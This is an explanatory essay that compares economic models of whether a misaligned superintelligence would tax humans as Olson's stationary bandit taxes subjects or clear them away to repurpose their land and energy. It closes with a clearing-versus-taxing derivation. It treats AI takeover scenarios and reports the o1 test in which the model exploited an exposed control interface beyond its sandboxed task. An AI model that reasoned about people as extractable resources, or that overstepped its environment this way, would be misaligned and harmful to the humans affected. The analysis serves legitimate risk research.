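# Would a superintelligence that taxed humans still displace them? The value of people's output against the value of the land, energy and matter they use

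## The question: when does a ruler keep its subjects?

A superintelligence is an AI system far more capable than any human or human organization at nearly every task. It is misaligned if it pursues goals that give no weight, or the wrong weight, to what humans want. Many writers on AI risk expect a misaligned superintelligence to destroy humanity because people use resources it would want for something else. Thompson (2026), in *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, disagrees, arguing that a patient AI with nobody to stop it would tax people as a settled ruler taxes subjects. An obvious objection is that people occupy land, burn energy and tie up matter, and the AI might earn more from those resources with the people gone.

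The argument about taxation is much older than the debate about AI. It comes from Mancur Olson, an economist at the University of Maryland, who asked why people have so often lived under rulers who robbed them, and why they were usually better off with such a ruler than with none.

### Roving and stationary bandits

Olson (1993), in *Dictatorship, Democracy, and Development*, began with China in the 1920s, when warlords held much of the country. They had no claim to legitimacy, taxed the population heavily and kept much of the money. One of them, Feng Yu-hsiang, was known for using his army against bandits, and he defeated a fairly large band led by White Wolf. Most people in Feng's domain apparently much preferred him to the bandits, which puzzled Olson because the bandits robbed them and left, while Feng stayed and kept robbing them.

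Olson's explanation is that the two kinds of thief have different things to lose. A roving bandit takes everything he can, because anything he leaves behind will go to the next gang. Villagers who expect such raids have little reason to produce anything worth stealing, so the bandits get little too. A leader strong enough to hold a territory and keep other thieves out becomes what Olson called a stationary bandit, and he does better by taking a regular, predictable share. The villagers know they can keep the rest, so they plant, save and trade, and he has more to tax. He also has reason to forbid the murder or maiming of his subjects, since each of them is a source of payments. Olson compared him to a rancher who protects and waters his cattle, and thought the usual comparison to a wolf among elk was misleading.

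He called the ruler's stake in his subjects' output an encompassing interest. Because the ruler takes a share of everything they produce, he gains when they produce more and loses when they produce less. A ruler who collects a third of any rise in national income will pay for public goods, such as a peaceful order, up to the point where the last dollar he spends raises that income by three dollars. Beyond that point he would get back less than he spent. A petty thief in a large society has such a small share of its output that he ignores the damage he does.

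A ruler may protect his subjects even if he despises them, so the theory looks as if it might also apply to a machine that cares nothing for people.

### Why the best tax rate lies below 100 percent

A selfish ruler wants as much revenue as he can get, but the highest tax rate does not raise the most revenue. Olson illustrates this in *Power and Prosperity* (2000). If a ruler cuts his rate from 95 to 90 percent, he gives up about a twentieth of his revenue on any given output. But his subjects now keep 10 percent of what they make instead of 5, which doubles their reward for working, and output may well rise by far more than the ruler gave up.

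McGuire and Olson formalized the idea in *The Economics of Autocracy and Majority Rule* (1996), and McGuire restated the model in *Failures in Governance* (2001). If *t* is the tax rate and *r(t)* is the fraction of potential output that remains after people respond to the tax by working, investing and trading less, then the ruler's revenue, as a fraction of potential output, is *t* × *r(t)*. He collects nothing at a rate of zero. If people stop producing at some very high rate, he collects nothing there either, so revenue peaks at a rate in between.

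Suppose a valley could produce 100 sacks of grain a year if nobody taxed it, and each percentage point of tax reduces output by one sack, so that *r(t)* = 1 − *t*. The numbers are invented, and real losses need not follow a straight line.

| Tax rate | Output (sacks) | Ruler takes | Subjects keep |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90 | 9 | 81 |
| 30% | 70 | 21 | 49 |
| 50% | 50 | 25 | 25 |
| 70% | 30 | 21 | 9 |
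| 90% | 10 | 9 | 1 |

The ruler collects the most at a tax rate of 50 percent. A slightly higher rate would take more of each sack but shrink the harvest, and at 50 percent the two effects cancel. In symbols, the condition is *r* + *t* × *r′* = 0, where *r′* is the (negative) slope of *r*. If people responded twice as strongly, so that each percentage point of tax cut the harvest by two sacks, the best rate would fall to 25 percent and the ruler's revenue to 12.5 sacks. In general, Olson says, the more production a tax destroys, the lower the rate at which revenue peaks.

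The ruler also decides how much to spend on order, roads and the like. Azfar and McGuire (2001), in *The Natural Economic Advantage of Dictatorship over Democracy*, model his aim as maximizing tax receipts minus this spending. At a tax rate of 50 percent, he keeps spending until the last sack he spends adds only two sacks to the harvest, because he collects one of those two in tax.

Such a ruler can still be bad for his subjects. In the example, he leaves them 25 sacks out of the 100 they could have grown without him. Olson believed that real autocrats often went this far. The Bourbon kings of France and the Habsburg kings of Spain collected all they could, and the Roman Empire eventually pushed its taxes at least to the revenue-maximizing level. In the model, though, a secure and far-sighted ruler would not take everything.

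### What subjects can pay, and how long a ruler will wait

Taxable output is what people produce beyond what they need to stay alive and working, and it is the most a ruler can take year after year. Suppose the people of the valley need 20 sacks to live. At the 50 percent rate they keep 25, which is enough. If they needed 30, a ruler who wanted them alive next year could tax them at no more than about 45 percent.

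A person's subsistence footprint is the least land, energy and matter needed to keep that person alive. People in a rich society may use many times more than this, and a ruler could take away the difference without killing anyone.

Olson noted in passing, in an article about dictatorship and democracy, that hunter-gatherers had little or no incentive to subjugate another tribe or keep slaves, because captives could not produce enough above their own subsistence to justify guarding them. He cited a survey of ethnographic accounts in which slaves hardly appear among the simplest societies but are rather common among more advanced agricultural ones. The remark matters here because the stationary bandit's restraint depends on his subjects producing enough to be worth keeping.

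Restraint also depends on patience. Economists measure patience with a discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 by which they multiply a gain due next period to get its value now. A more patient agent has a discount factor closer to 1. With a discount factor of 0.9, a sack of grain due next year is worth 0.9 sacks today, and a payment of 5 sacks every year forever, starting now, is worth 5 ÷ (1 − 0.9), or 50 sacks. With a discount factor of 0.8, the same stream is worth only 25.

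Suppose a farmer owns oxen worth 40 sacks, and the ruler collects 5 sacks a year from the land they plow. The ruler would lose that income if he took the oxen. A ruler with the factor of 0.9 leaves them alone, while one with 0.8 seizes them. Olson's extreme case is a ruler who thinks only of the coming year, and who gains by confiscating any asset worth more than the tax it yields that year. A ruler with no reason to care about the future has the same incentives as a roving bandit and, in Olson's view, becomes one. Olson suggested that a king's subjects therefore had reason to be sincere when they wished him a long life.

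Nobody can hold even a patient autocrat to a promise never to confiscate property, because no judge in his domain can overrule him. Subjects who doubt the promise will invest less. Olson admitted that his model was somewhat too optimistic here, since it assumed both that the ruler would be patient and that his subjects would believe he was.

### What the bandit cannot do with the land

So far the ruler has only had to decide how much to tax and how much to spend on public goods. He has not had to consider other uses for the valley.

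This comes from how McGuire and Olson built the model. Output depends on public goods and on a single quantity that stands for labor and all other private inputs. McGuire holds that quantity constant, and in *Investment in Public Capital, Distribution, and Governance* (2015) he confirms that the original argument treated every factor other than public goods as fixed in supply. He then lets people choose how many hours to work, but output in this version comes only from labor and public goods, with no role for land. The ruler in these models can encourage or discourage his subjects but cannot replace them.

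McGuire came closest to the missing case when he considered a country with an internal colony, a population that the home group taxes purely for its own benefit. He showed that the home government treats the colony as a selfish autocrat treats his subjects, taxing at the rate that raises the most revenue and investing only what will pay for itself in extra taxes. But in his model each economy has its own labor and material inputs, which stay where they are, so the home government cannot move its own people onto the colony's land.

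The missing idea is opportunity cost. CORE Econ's *Modelling a self-interested political elite*, a unit of an economics textbook, defines it as what you lose by choosing one action over the next best alternative. Its example is someone who takes a vacation instead of a boring, badly paid summer job. The vacation has a low opportunity cost because the job was worth little. The opportunity cost of using a resource one way is what it would have earned in its best alternative use. In Olson's story, leaving the land to its people has an opportunity cost of zero, because without them the land would earn the bandit nothing.

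This was a reasonable simplification for a warlord in the 1920s, who could hardly farm a province without peasants. It is much less reasonable for an AI that can build and run its own machines. Olson's article opens with a villager in southern Italy who thought monarchy was the best form of government because the king owns the country and, like the owner of a house, fixes the wiring when it is wrong. Olson objected that an owner of everything would also charge a monopoly rent. Another possible objection is that the owner of a house may tear it down if the plot is worth more without it, just as ranchers sell their herds when the pasture would earn more as wheat fields.

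### The comparison

The answer therefore depends on people's taxable output and on repurposing value, which is what the AI would earn per period if it put the resources people use to its own best use. In the valley, the ruler collects 25 sacks a year at his best tax rate. If he could get only 10 sacks by working the same land with machines, he would keep his subjects. If he could get 40, he would lose 15 sacks a year by keeping them. Patience on his part would not protect them, because the gain from machines would also recur every year. The one-time clearing cost of removing people and converting the resources they used counts in favor of keeping them.

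There are three views on whether a superintelligence would keep its human subjects. On the taxation view, which Thompson defends, a patient AI would tax people because their continuing output would be worth more to it than anything it could gain by plundering them. On the displacement view, the AI would clear people away because their land, energy and matter would be worth more in other uses. On the preservation view, keeping humanity alive would take such a small share of a superintelligence's resources that even a slight motive to spare people would be enough, whether or not their output matched the value of what they used.

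Comparing all three requires some common assumptions. One is that the AI is strong enough to do as it likes. Human rulers are restrained by the risk of being overthrown. The dictator in CORE Econ's model could set taxes at $89 million a year, but he would then expect to last only two years, so he settles for $57.5 million and an expected five years. For an AI that nobody can overthrow, the only remaining restraint is the effect of its taxes on what people produce.

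The AI also has no concern for humans, unless a view adds some, as the cheap-preservation view does. It tries to maximize revenue, meaning resources of any kind that serve its goals, whether or not they are money. This last assumption is open to doubt even for human beings. Marginal Revolution's *Are stationary bandits better?* (2006), a post on an economics blog, objects that much of Olson's argument treats the stationary bandit as something like a profit-maximizer, and names Stalin and Mao as stationary bandits who do not fit. Olson himself called his assumption of rational self-interest a caricature. A ruler who wants something other than revenue may destroy taxpayers, or keep them, even when doing so reduces his revenue. But the dispute between taxation and displacement is about which brings in more revenue, and that question has a definite answer for a revenue-maximizer.

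## The case that a patient AI would tax people

Thompson, an economist, puts a superintelligence in the place of Olson's ruler. His AI is acquisitive, meaning it wants resources for a goal of its own that people may not know or understand. He posted the paper in November 2025 and revised it in June 2026, adding references to research on AI systems that would let people shut them down.

The 2025 version describes this AI in four situations, which Thompson considers progressively worse for people. In the first, a human government can punish the AI. In the second, the AI is too strong to punish but has rivals. In the third, it has no rivals, and in the fourth, it gets only one chance to take anything. The AI in the third situation is the closest to Olson's stationary bandit, and the question of displacement arises most sharply there.

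### Tax or steal

People in the model produce zinc, which stands for anything an AI might want from them. In each period the AI can trade, steal or tax. People cannot flee or fight back, so the outcome depends only on the AI's choice.

If the AI trades, it pays for the zinc. If it steals, it takes everything and earns a large amount, *S*. After that it earns only a small amount, *s*, each period, because people who have just lost everything have little reason to produce as much again, and the theft may also have ruined the workers and equipment they relied on. If it taxes, it gives nothing in return but leaves people enough to keep working, and it earns a moderate amount, *T*, every period.

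Thompson assumes that *S* is larger than *T*, that *T* is larger than *s*, and that trading earns the AI less than any of the three. The AI therefore never trades, because it can tax away what it would otherwise have to buy. It has to choose between one big haul (*S*) followed by poor ones (*s*) and a moderate income (*T*) forever.

Suppose the AI has a discount factor of *δ*. Taxing forever is worth *T* ÷ (1 − *δ*) to it today. Stealing is worth *S* now plus *s* in every later period, or *S* + *δs* ÷ (1 − *δ*). Taxing is at least as good when

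*δ*(*S* − *s*) ≥ *S* − *T*.

With the invented numbers *S* = 30, *T* = 10 and *s* = 2, an AI that steals gains 20 once and then loses 8 in every later period. The condition becomes 28*δ* ≥ 20, so the AI taxes if its discount factor is at least 5/7, or about 0.71.

| Discount factor | Value of taxing | Value of stealing |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 20 | 32 |
| 5/7 (about 0.71) | 35 | 35 |
| 0.9 | 100 | 48 |
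| 0.99 | 1,000 | 228 |

An AI does not need to be very patient to prefer taxing. An AI at the threshold is indifferent between 10 units now and 14 units next period, so only a less patient AI would steal. Every period in the model has the same structure, so an AI that prefers taxing today will still prefer it tomorrow, provided *S*, *T* and *s* stay the same.

The threshold depends on the numbers chosen. If people had built up so much wealth that the AI could seize 100 at once, it would need a discount factor of about 0.92 to hold back. If people went on producing fairly well after a theft, so that *s* was 8 instead of 2, the threshold would be about 0.91. The AI holds back because theft reduces later output, so the smaller that reduction is, the more patient the AI has to be.

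### Why a digital mind might be patient

Thompson expects a superintelligence to be easily patient enough to tax people. Unlike a human ruler, a digital mind has no natural lifespan and can keep backup copies of itself. Nearly all of its existence lies in the future, so Thompson thinks it will give the future much more weight than a person would.

An AI could last for a million years and still be impatient, though, because its goals might favor quick results or because it might expect to lose its position. If an AI with a discount factor of 0.99 sees a 30 percent chance each period that a rival will take over its territory, it should multiply 0.99 by 0.7, its chance of keeping the territory, and act as if its discount factor were about 0.69. At that factor, the AI in the example would steal. But Thompson's monopolist has no serious rivals, so the risk of losing territory to a rival matters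 more before one AI becomes dominant.

He also suggests that a patient AI might limit its own power, as rulers have sometimes done to persuade their subjects to invest. An AI could publish a fixed tax schedule, cap its share of output or promise some due process before it takes property. If people believed the promise and produced enough more to raise the AI's tax income from 10 to 12, the threshold in the example would fall from 0.71 to 0.64. As with Olson's autocrat, nobody could enforce the promise, so people would have to infer from the AI's interests or record that it meant to keep its promise.

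The same reasoning applies to some harms other than theft. An AI that pollutes the air or water while pursuing its goals is in effect taking those resources from the people who use them. A patient monopolist would limit its pollution to a level people could live with, because sick or dying people produce less for it to tax.

### Sanctions, flight and payment in advance

The other three situations matter to Thompson's overall claim that an AI will take everything only if people cannot punish it, they cannot leave, and the AI is impatient.

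Under an effective government, the AI can either trade with people or steal from them. People will punish a theft only if they would lose less by punishing it than they would from the theft itself. If they would lose 10 from a theft and 3 from imposing the sanction, the threat is credible and the AI trades. If they would lose 15 from imposing the sanction, the AI can steal safely. People would therefore put up with some small thefts, as they already put up with some crime because perfect policing would cost too much. Thompson argues that the AI does not need good values to obey the law here, because when the sanction is credible, it can get more of whatever it wants by trading than by stealing.

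This fails once the AI is far stronger than any government. But suppose other AIs of equal strength control the neighboring territories. If the local AI steals everything, people can move some of their productive capacity to a rival that takes less, perhaps because it needs less of some resource, such as zinc. The local AI can avoid this by skimming, or taking little enough that people prefer to stay. Thompson assumes that people leave for good after a single full theft. He then gets the same inequality as before, except that *T* is now the income from skimming and *s* is what the AI still earns after people have gone. He calls the result a "market for theft", in which powerful AIs compete for people by stealing less from them.

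This is less reassuring than it may sound. The AIs might collude, as Thompson acknowledges, or people might be unable to move. The model also assumes that when people leave, the AI loses their productive capacity and gains no income from the land they vacate.

Thompson's last situation looks the worst, because an AI can deal with people only once and has no future income to protect. He imagines many powerful AIs, each with a shaky claim to what people own. People know that an AI will steal any large surplus, so they produce only enough to live on. An AI could still rob them, but they have so little that Thompson assumes it would do better to ignore them and use its energy and computing power for something else.

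The AI can also pay in advance for zinc that people have not yet made. They have a reason to deliver, since the AI will take what little they have if they don't. Waiting for delivery makes the trade worth less to the AI, so it pays in advance only if it is patient enough. If trade is worth 10 to it and ignoring people is worth 6, it makes the trade when its discount factor over the wait is at least 0.6. Otherwise it leaves them alone, and they stay poor but are not plundered. Thompson takes much of this from the economist Peter Leeson, who had modeled trade with bandits. He ranks the case as the worst of the four for people, although a patient AI in this model pays them for their output, which the monopolist never does.

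The argument has some force because an AI cannot steal what people have not yet produced, so people who can refuse to produce still have something to bargain with. Refusing would not help them if the AI wanted something that already exists, such as the land they live on.

### Enslavement, and an AI that needs nothing

Thompson accepts that his monopolist might enslave people, and he sees this as a variation on the same case. A slave owner holds a property right to someone else's output and pays no market wage for it. An owner who wants that output for a long time has reason to keep his slaves productive. The AI would supply food, healthcare and education if these raised the total it could extract, and it would avoid torture to the extent that it reduced output.

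That is an argument only against pointless cruelty toward people whose work the AI wants. It would not protect the very old, or anyone else whose upkeep cost more than their labor was worth. It would also give the AI no reason to avoid cruelty that made people work harder.

Thompson also considers an AI that does not rely on people at all. It has little reason to steal from them, but it might do them great harm as a side effect. His answer draws on the economist Ronald Coase, who argued that people can settle disputes over pollution and similar harms by bargaining, as long as the costs of bargaining are low enough. A factory's neighbors, for example, might pay its owner to install a filter. Thompson suggests that people might similarly bribe the AI to limit the harm it causes, and that the greater the harm, the more reason they would have to find a way to pay.

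However, people may be unable to pay the AI enough to reduce the harm, even if they want to. If reducing it would cost the AI 50 and people can offer at most 20, no bargain is possible, however much they stand to lose. It is also unclear what they could offer an AI that does not rely on them. They might own something it wants, but an AI strong enough to ignore human governments could presumably take it.

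### Would an AI let itself become so powerful?

Thompson's monopolist is already dominant when the model begins. Gans (2018) had earlier raised the possibility that an AI would refuse to take the steps that lead to dominance. His paper, *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence*, which *AI & Society* published in 2026, considers an AI whose only goal is to make paperclips, an example from the philosopher Nick Bostrom.

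Gans, an economist at the University of Toronto, starts with a "jungle economy", in which anyone can take everything from anyone weaker without any loss to themselves. Suppose an AI makes paperclips and can always use more resources. If it were stronger than every human, it would end up with all the resources, but it does not start out that strong. Gans assumes that it can improve itself only by switching on other AIs with specialized goals, so to gain power it must switch on an AI whose goal is power. That AI would be stronger than the paperclip AI and would take its resources, leaving it with no paperclips. The paperclip AI therefore has the same reason to avoid switching on a power-seeking AI as people have to avoid switching on a paperclip AI. It would still use research AIs, since these could not seize anything from it, but it would have to get its resources by voluntary trade.

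Gans doubts that building the power-seeking AI to hand over everything it takes would solve the problem. He argues that such an AI could never be certain its job was done, so it would go on gathering power in case it needed more.

The result depends on the assumption that an AI that improves itself becomes, or must create, a different agent with different goals, as Gans acknowledges. If an AI can make itself more powerful and keep its original goal, the result no longer holds and the AI takes everything. Gans leaves the question of whether an AI can do this to AI researchers and philosophers, and describes his paper as a set of conditions that would give some assurance if they were true.

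The two economists reach opposite conclusions about an AI that does become dominant because they model people differently. In the jungle economy, people hold part of a fixed stock of resources, and an AI that takes their share loses nothing later. In Thompson's model, people produce something new every period, so an AI that robs them gives up some of what it could have gained later. Real people both hold resources and produce with them.

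### Where the tax base comes from

Thompson's argument depends on the AI valuing what people produce. A superintelligence could presumably make zinc far better than people can, so it is not obvious why it would tax theirs. In a footnote to the 2025 version, he appeals to comparative advantage, the principle from trade theory that even someone who is better at everything gains by leaving some of the work to others.

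Suppose an hour of the AI's computing time could yield either 50 tons of zinc or one spacecraft design, and the AI needs both. People take 500 hours to make 50 tons of zinc and cannot design spacecraft at all. Every 500 hours they spend making zinc frees an hour of the AI's time for design. People can be far less productive than the AI and still save it time, because its time is scarce and has better uses. This saving is the tax base, so the AI has an interest in protecting it.

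This is sound economics, but it assumes that both parties are present and addresses only how they should divide the work, not whether the stronger party would gain by replacing the weaker one. Those 500 hours of human work also use food, energy and space. If the AI could use the same resources to run more than an hour of extra computing, it would be worse off keeping the people. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, made a related point before Thompson's paper appeared. In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight* (2024), he observed that a billionaire who wants a cookie will not pay $77 for yours if he can get one for less elsewhere.

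Thompson counts the opportunity cost of the AI's effort. If it made zinc itself, it would have less time for engineering, and if it robbed people who own almost nothing, it would give up better uses of that effort. He does not count what the AI gives up by leaving land and energy in human hands. In the four situations, the AI can trade with people, steal or skim from them, tax them, or ignore them, but it cannot remove them and use their resources itself.

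This gap in the tax-or-steal inequality comes from assuming that *s* is small. Thompson defines *s* as what the AI goes on taking from people after it has robbed them. Since those people have little reason to work, it is reasonable to assume that *s* is less than *T*. An AI that cleared people away would have a different later income, which might be larger than *T*. If it were, no amount of patience could make taxation the better choice. With *T* = 10 and a later income of 12, the condition would require a discount factor of about 1.11, and a discount factor cannot exceed 1.

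So the result depends on the model's assumptions that people's output is worth having and that the AI has no better use for the resources they live on. Thompson argues briefly for the first assumption and gives no argument for the second.

No published reply seems to have made this objection to him directly. Marginal Revolution's *Some Economics of Artificial Super Intelligence* (2025) welcomed the paper as a formal contribution to a debate that has had too few, and cautioned against treating any single paper as the last word, but it did not examine the model.

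*Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (Mohseni, 2026) comes closest to a formal answer, though its survey of earlier work does not mention Thompson. In its model, people and an AI divide a fixed stock of resources, so the AI cannot use the resources that sustain people. The AI is fully productive only if people receive enough to sustain their labor, institutions and infrastructure. If they receive less, its productivity drops to some fraction of the full amount, and a larger fraction means the AI is more independent of people.

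Suppose people need a tenth of all resources. An AI that cares nothing for them can leave them that tenth and use the other 90 percent at full productivity, or it can keep everything and work less productively without them. It produces more by leaving them the tenth as long as its productivity without them would be below 90 percent of the full amount. It would therefore keep doing so if it could manage only 60 percent alone, but would stop if it could manage 95 percent.

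Mohseni assumes, without claiming to prove, that AI will grow more independent as it becomes more capable. If new kinds of work for people keep appearing, as they might, AI's dependence on people need not end. Mohseni also asks whether people would be better off than they were before AI, which is a higher standard than Thompson's question of whether they would escape ruin. But the payment that keeps human labor going is close to what Thompson's monopolist leaves its subjects, and in Mohseni's model an uncaring AI withdraws it as soon as people cost more than they add. Thompson's AI never faces that choice, because in his model the resources people use have no other use.

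## The case that a patient AI would displace people

People who hold the displacement view claim only that the resources that keep people alive would be worth more to a superintelligence in other uses. This could be true even if human work had some value to it.

Most of them developed the argument in reply to the idea that a superintelligence would trade with people, so they write more about trade than about taxes. But a ruler can tax away, without payment, what a trader would have to buy, so an AI that would rather take people's land than trade with them might still prefer taxing them to taking the land.

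### What comparative advantage proves

In the essay with the $77 cookie, Yudkowsky explains the law of comparative advantage, which economists credit to David Ricardo. He uses two invented countries, one of which is better than the other at everything.

| | Time to make 10 hot dogs | Time to make 15 buns |
|---|---|---|
| Freedonia | 6 hours | 4 hours |
| Sylvania | 10 hours | 10 hours |

Each country wants 30 hot dogs and 30 buns. Without trade, Freedonia works 26 hours to make them and Sylvania works 50. If Freedonia bakes 30 extra buns and swaps them for 15 Sylvanian hot dogs, Freedonia makes 60 buns and 15 hot dogs in 25 hours, and Sylvania makes 45 hot dogs in 45 hours. Both countries eat as much as before and work less.

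They gain because they give up different numbers of buns to make a hot dog. In the time it takes to make one hot dog, Freedonia could make 2.25 buns and Sylvania only 1.5, so both are better off trading at any price between 1.5 and 2.25 buns per hot dog. Econlib's *AI and Comparative Advantage* points out that the theorem doesn't determine how they divide the gain. If Freedonia drove the hardest possible bargain, it would get 20 hot dogs for its 30 buns and save 4 hours, while Sylvania would work 50 hours, the same as without trade.

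Yudkowsky accepts all of this but objects that the arithmetic depends on the "oversimplifying assumption that everyone's labor just ontologically goes on existing". The example compares trading with not trading, and the Sylvanians are alive in both cases. He writes that when Europeans reached the Americas, they could not count on doing best by trading peacefully with Native Americans and leaving them their land, because Native Americans' labor was not necessarily worth more than the land they lived on.

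His example becomes a case of displacement if every hour of work requires an hour of stove time and Freedonia has plenty of cooks but no spare stoves. Trade at the original price would then save Freedonia one hour of stove time, while taking Sylvania's stoves would give it 50 more hours.

Even if Freedonia taxed away everything the Sylvanians cooked, it would gain less than it would by using their stoves itself, because it can get more out of a stove than they can, whatever they cook. Seizing every hot dog and bun they made in their 50 hours, leaving them nothing to eat, would save Freedonia only 26 hours of cooking. If it made them specialize in hot dogs, it would save 30.

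That is absolute advantage. Under Ricardo's law, it is irrelevant to whether trade beats no trade, but it matters a great deal to whether displacement beats both. *Comparative and absolute advantage in AI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gives an example of how lopsided the choice could become. A person needs 10,000 joules of energy to make either a hamburger or a cat video. An AI needs 5 joules for a hamburger and 20 for a video. If the person makes a video and swaps it for two hamburgers, the person saves 10,000 joules and the AI saves 10. But the AI could have made 500 videos with the 10,000 joules the person used to make one.

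According to the post, powerful countries do not treat weaker ones this way because hardly any country is better than another at everything, and because most of what an invader could gain is infrastructure and people, which take time and effort to rebuild or win over. An invader who destroyed them would lose most of what it could have gained, but an AI that could copy its own workers and build its own factories would lose much less.

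Sherrinford (2024), in *Why comparative advantage does not help horses*, argues that Ricardo's law does not apply in such cases, though Yudkowsky's wording may suggest that it applies and fails. The law concerns parties who can refuse to trade. A country that would lose by trading can stay out and supply itself, so any trade it accepts must leave it at least as well off. Horses never had that choice, so the law does not cover what happened when cars arrived and owners sent them to the glue factory.

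Sherrinford imagines a version of Ricardo's trade model in which the dictator of England has conquered Portugal. The dictator would still want an efficient division of labor between the two countries, but whether the Portuguese gained from it would depend on what he wanted. They could no longer choose to supply themselves, and the alternative to obeying him would be death.

This correction helps to separate two uses of comparative advantage. The first is to assure both sides that they will gain from trade, but it can't assure the subjects of Thompson's monopolist of that, because they cannot refuse anything. The second is to decide how to divide up work. An AI could still use it this way after a conquest, to get the most out of the people it kept, and Thompson's argument relies only on this second use.

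The economist Noah Smith has used comparative advantage to argue that people could keep well-paid jobs even if AI became better at every task. According to *I Don't See How Comparative Advantage Applies*, he also acknowledges that the argument can fail if people and AIs compete for a scarce resource such as energy.

### Taking the near resources too

In *But why would the AI kill us?* (2023), Nate Soares argues that an AI could harvest energy from both the Sun and Earth's living things, so it would not have to choose between them. It would only have to consider whether each source would yield more energy than it took to reach. Soares works with Yudkowsky at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit concerned with AI risk. He is responding to the common argument that a superintelligence would not need to compete with people because space holds far more energy and matter than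 Earth, so it could mine the asteroids and leave the planet alone.

This is the right comparison for a revenue-maximizer. A landlord with a thousand farms does not leave one idle just because he has 999 others. Likewise, the size of the solar system makes Earth a smaller part of the AI's income, but it does not make a profitable use of Earth unprofitable. The solar system's size would matter if the AI cared about people even slightly, and Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, replied to Soares along those lines.

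Soares suggests two ways an AI might use what people depend on. It could enclose the Sun to collect its energy, which would freeze Earth even if the AI never touched it. It could also burn living things as fuel. He recalls, though he says he had not checked the figure for years, that burning a square meter of the biosphere releases about ten times as much energy as a day's sunlight on the same area. If he is right, about ten days of sunlight would provide as much energy as the fuel. A patient AI would therefore care much more about the sunlight, though one in a great hurry might care about the fuel.

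He also answers the objection that people have not killed all the cows. People keep cows, he says, partly because they do not yet know how to rearrange the same matter into something more useful. If they learn to grow meat without the animal, the number of cows may collapse. In the same way, an AI would stop trading with people once it could turn their atoms into "an even better trading partner", or into a machine that needed no payment.

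The idea of replacing the trading partner had appeared earlier in *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk*, a survey by Sotala and Yampolskiy (2015) first released as a technical report in 2013. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do at least as well as people in a wide variety of domains. Sotala and Yampolskiy raised the idea while assessing a proposal by the economist Robin Hanson, who thought people should worry less about what AIs want and more about keeping them law-abiding. If AIs respected property rights, he argued, humanity could live on a small fraction of the world's wealth, much as retired people keep their savings even though the young could band together and take them.

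Sotala and Yampolskiy doubted that AIs would keep people for the sake of trade once people had negligible power. They wrote that this expectation presumes the AIs would lack either the will or the opportunity to eliminate people and replace them with a better trading partner. They compared replacing people in this way to clearing a forest to build homes.

They also thought that an AI could ruin people without breaking any property law. A much smarter trader could talk them into one bad bargain after another until they owned almost nothing. So displacement need not begin with violence, and an AI that bought people's land cheaply might be able to clear them off it at low cost.

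### An AI that always wants more

An AI would have no reason to take Earth's resources if it already had all it wanted. Yudkowsky grants that his argument depends on at least one superintelligence wanting all the sunlight, rather than stopping at a few gigawatts. His simplest reason for expecting this is that if a company built an AI that went off into the woods with a small solar panel, the company would consider it a failure and build another.

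He also thinks that training an AI to solve hard problems makes it persistent. His example comes from a security test of o1, a model that OpenAI released in 2024. The testers asked the model to break into a program and retrieve a secret, but a fault in their setup kept the program from starting. The model scanned the test network, found a control interface that the testers had left open by mistake, and used it to start a new copy of the program with instructions to print the secret. Yudkowsky sees no simple way to train an AI that solves hard problems but gives up when it meets such an obstacle. He adds that even a lazy AI might find it convenient to build a successor that was not lazy.

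In the test, a model persisted at a task that people had set it, which is very different from wanting all the sunlight. Still, an AI with modest wants wouldn't support the taxation view, because it would have little use for taxes either. Both views assume that the AI always has a use for more, but they disagree about how it can best get more from Earth.

### An economy with no place for people

Economists have modeled an AI that gives people nothing. In *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), Jakub Growiec and Klaus Prettner ask how much risk of extinction a society should accept in exchange for faster growth. They describe several ways an AI takeover could go wrong. In the first, the AI does not care whether people live or die.

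Their AI values some good that people do not need, which they label C† and illustrate with paperclips. It tries to get as much satisfaction from C† as it can over all future time, giving less weight to later periods. In each period it can spend the economy's output on C† or invest it in more machines:

growth in machines = output − C† − wear and tear.

In a well-run economy, human consumption would take the place of C†. Here the AI's goal doesn't include human consumption, so the AI diverts all energy and materials to paperclips and the machines that make them. However patient the AI is, people's probability of survival and their expected time left are both zero from the moment of takeover.

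The result depends on people having nothing to offer the AI. Olson's bandit, like the AI, does not care whether his subjects live, but he leaves them some grain because they will grow more. Growiec and Prettner do not give their AI this reason to feed people, because earlier in their model human thinking and software can do the same jobs. Machines multiply without limit while the human population does not, so output eventually depends almost entirely on machines.

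That step shows that people would contribute a tiny share of output, but not that they would produce less than the resources they use could earn elsewhere. A village might account for a millionth of an empire's income and still be the most profitable use of its valley. Settling the matter would require comparing what people produce with what machines would produce from the same energy and materials, and the model does not include that comparison.

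The equations also leave out land and energy. Growiec and Prettner assume that energy will be plentiful enough not to hold back growth. They discuss scarcity separately, in words, arguing that energy is finite, that people need some of it, and that an AI maximizing almost any goal would seek more and more. This is a reasonable argument for displacement, but Yudkowsky and Soares make much the same one.

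Another of their cases is closer to Soares's point about cows. The AI values some of what people consume, but not something they need to live, such as fresh water or oxygen. If the AI does not yet have the technology to supply one without the other, it keeps supplying both, and people survive until it discovers how to separate the two, and then they die.

### Adding the missing option

A model can show whether an AI would tax people or displace them only if the AI in it can profit either from people's work or from their resources. Thompson's model needs only one more option to meet this condition. The derivation that follows is original to this reference, not taken from Thompson.

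As before, *T* is the tax per period, *S* the haul from a theft, *s* the takings in each later period and *δ* the discount factor. Now let the AI clear people away as well. This costs it *K*, the clearing cost, in the first period, when it earns nothing because it is busy converting what people used. From the next period on, it earns *R*, the repurposing value, in every period. Clearing is therefore worth

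*δR* ÷ (1 − *δ*) − *K*

and taxing is still worth *T* ÷ (1 − *δ*). Multiplying both by 1 − *δ* and rearranging, clearing beats taxing when

*δR* − *T* > (1 − *δ*)*K*.

This example uses the earlier numbers, *S* = 30, *T* = 10 and *s* = 2, and adds two more invented ones, *R* = 12 and *K* = 40. An AI that clears people away instead of taxing them gives up 10 units of tax in the first period and spends another 40. It then gets 12 units instead of 10 in every later period. This amounts to investing 50 units to earn an extra 2 per period, a return of 4 percent. This is worthwhile if the AI's discount factor is above 1 ÷ 1.04, or about 0.96.

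| Discount factor | Value of stealing | Value of taxing | Value of clearing | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 33 | 25 | −22 | Steal |
| 0.8 | 38 | 50 | 8 | Tax |
| 0.99 | 228 | 1,000 | 1,148 | Clear |

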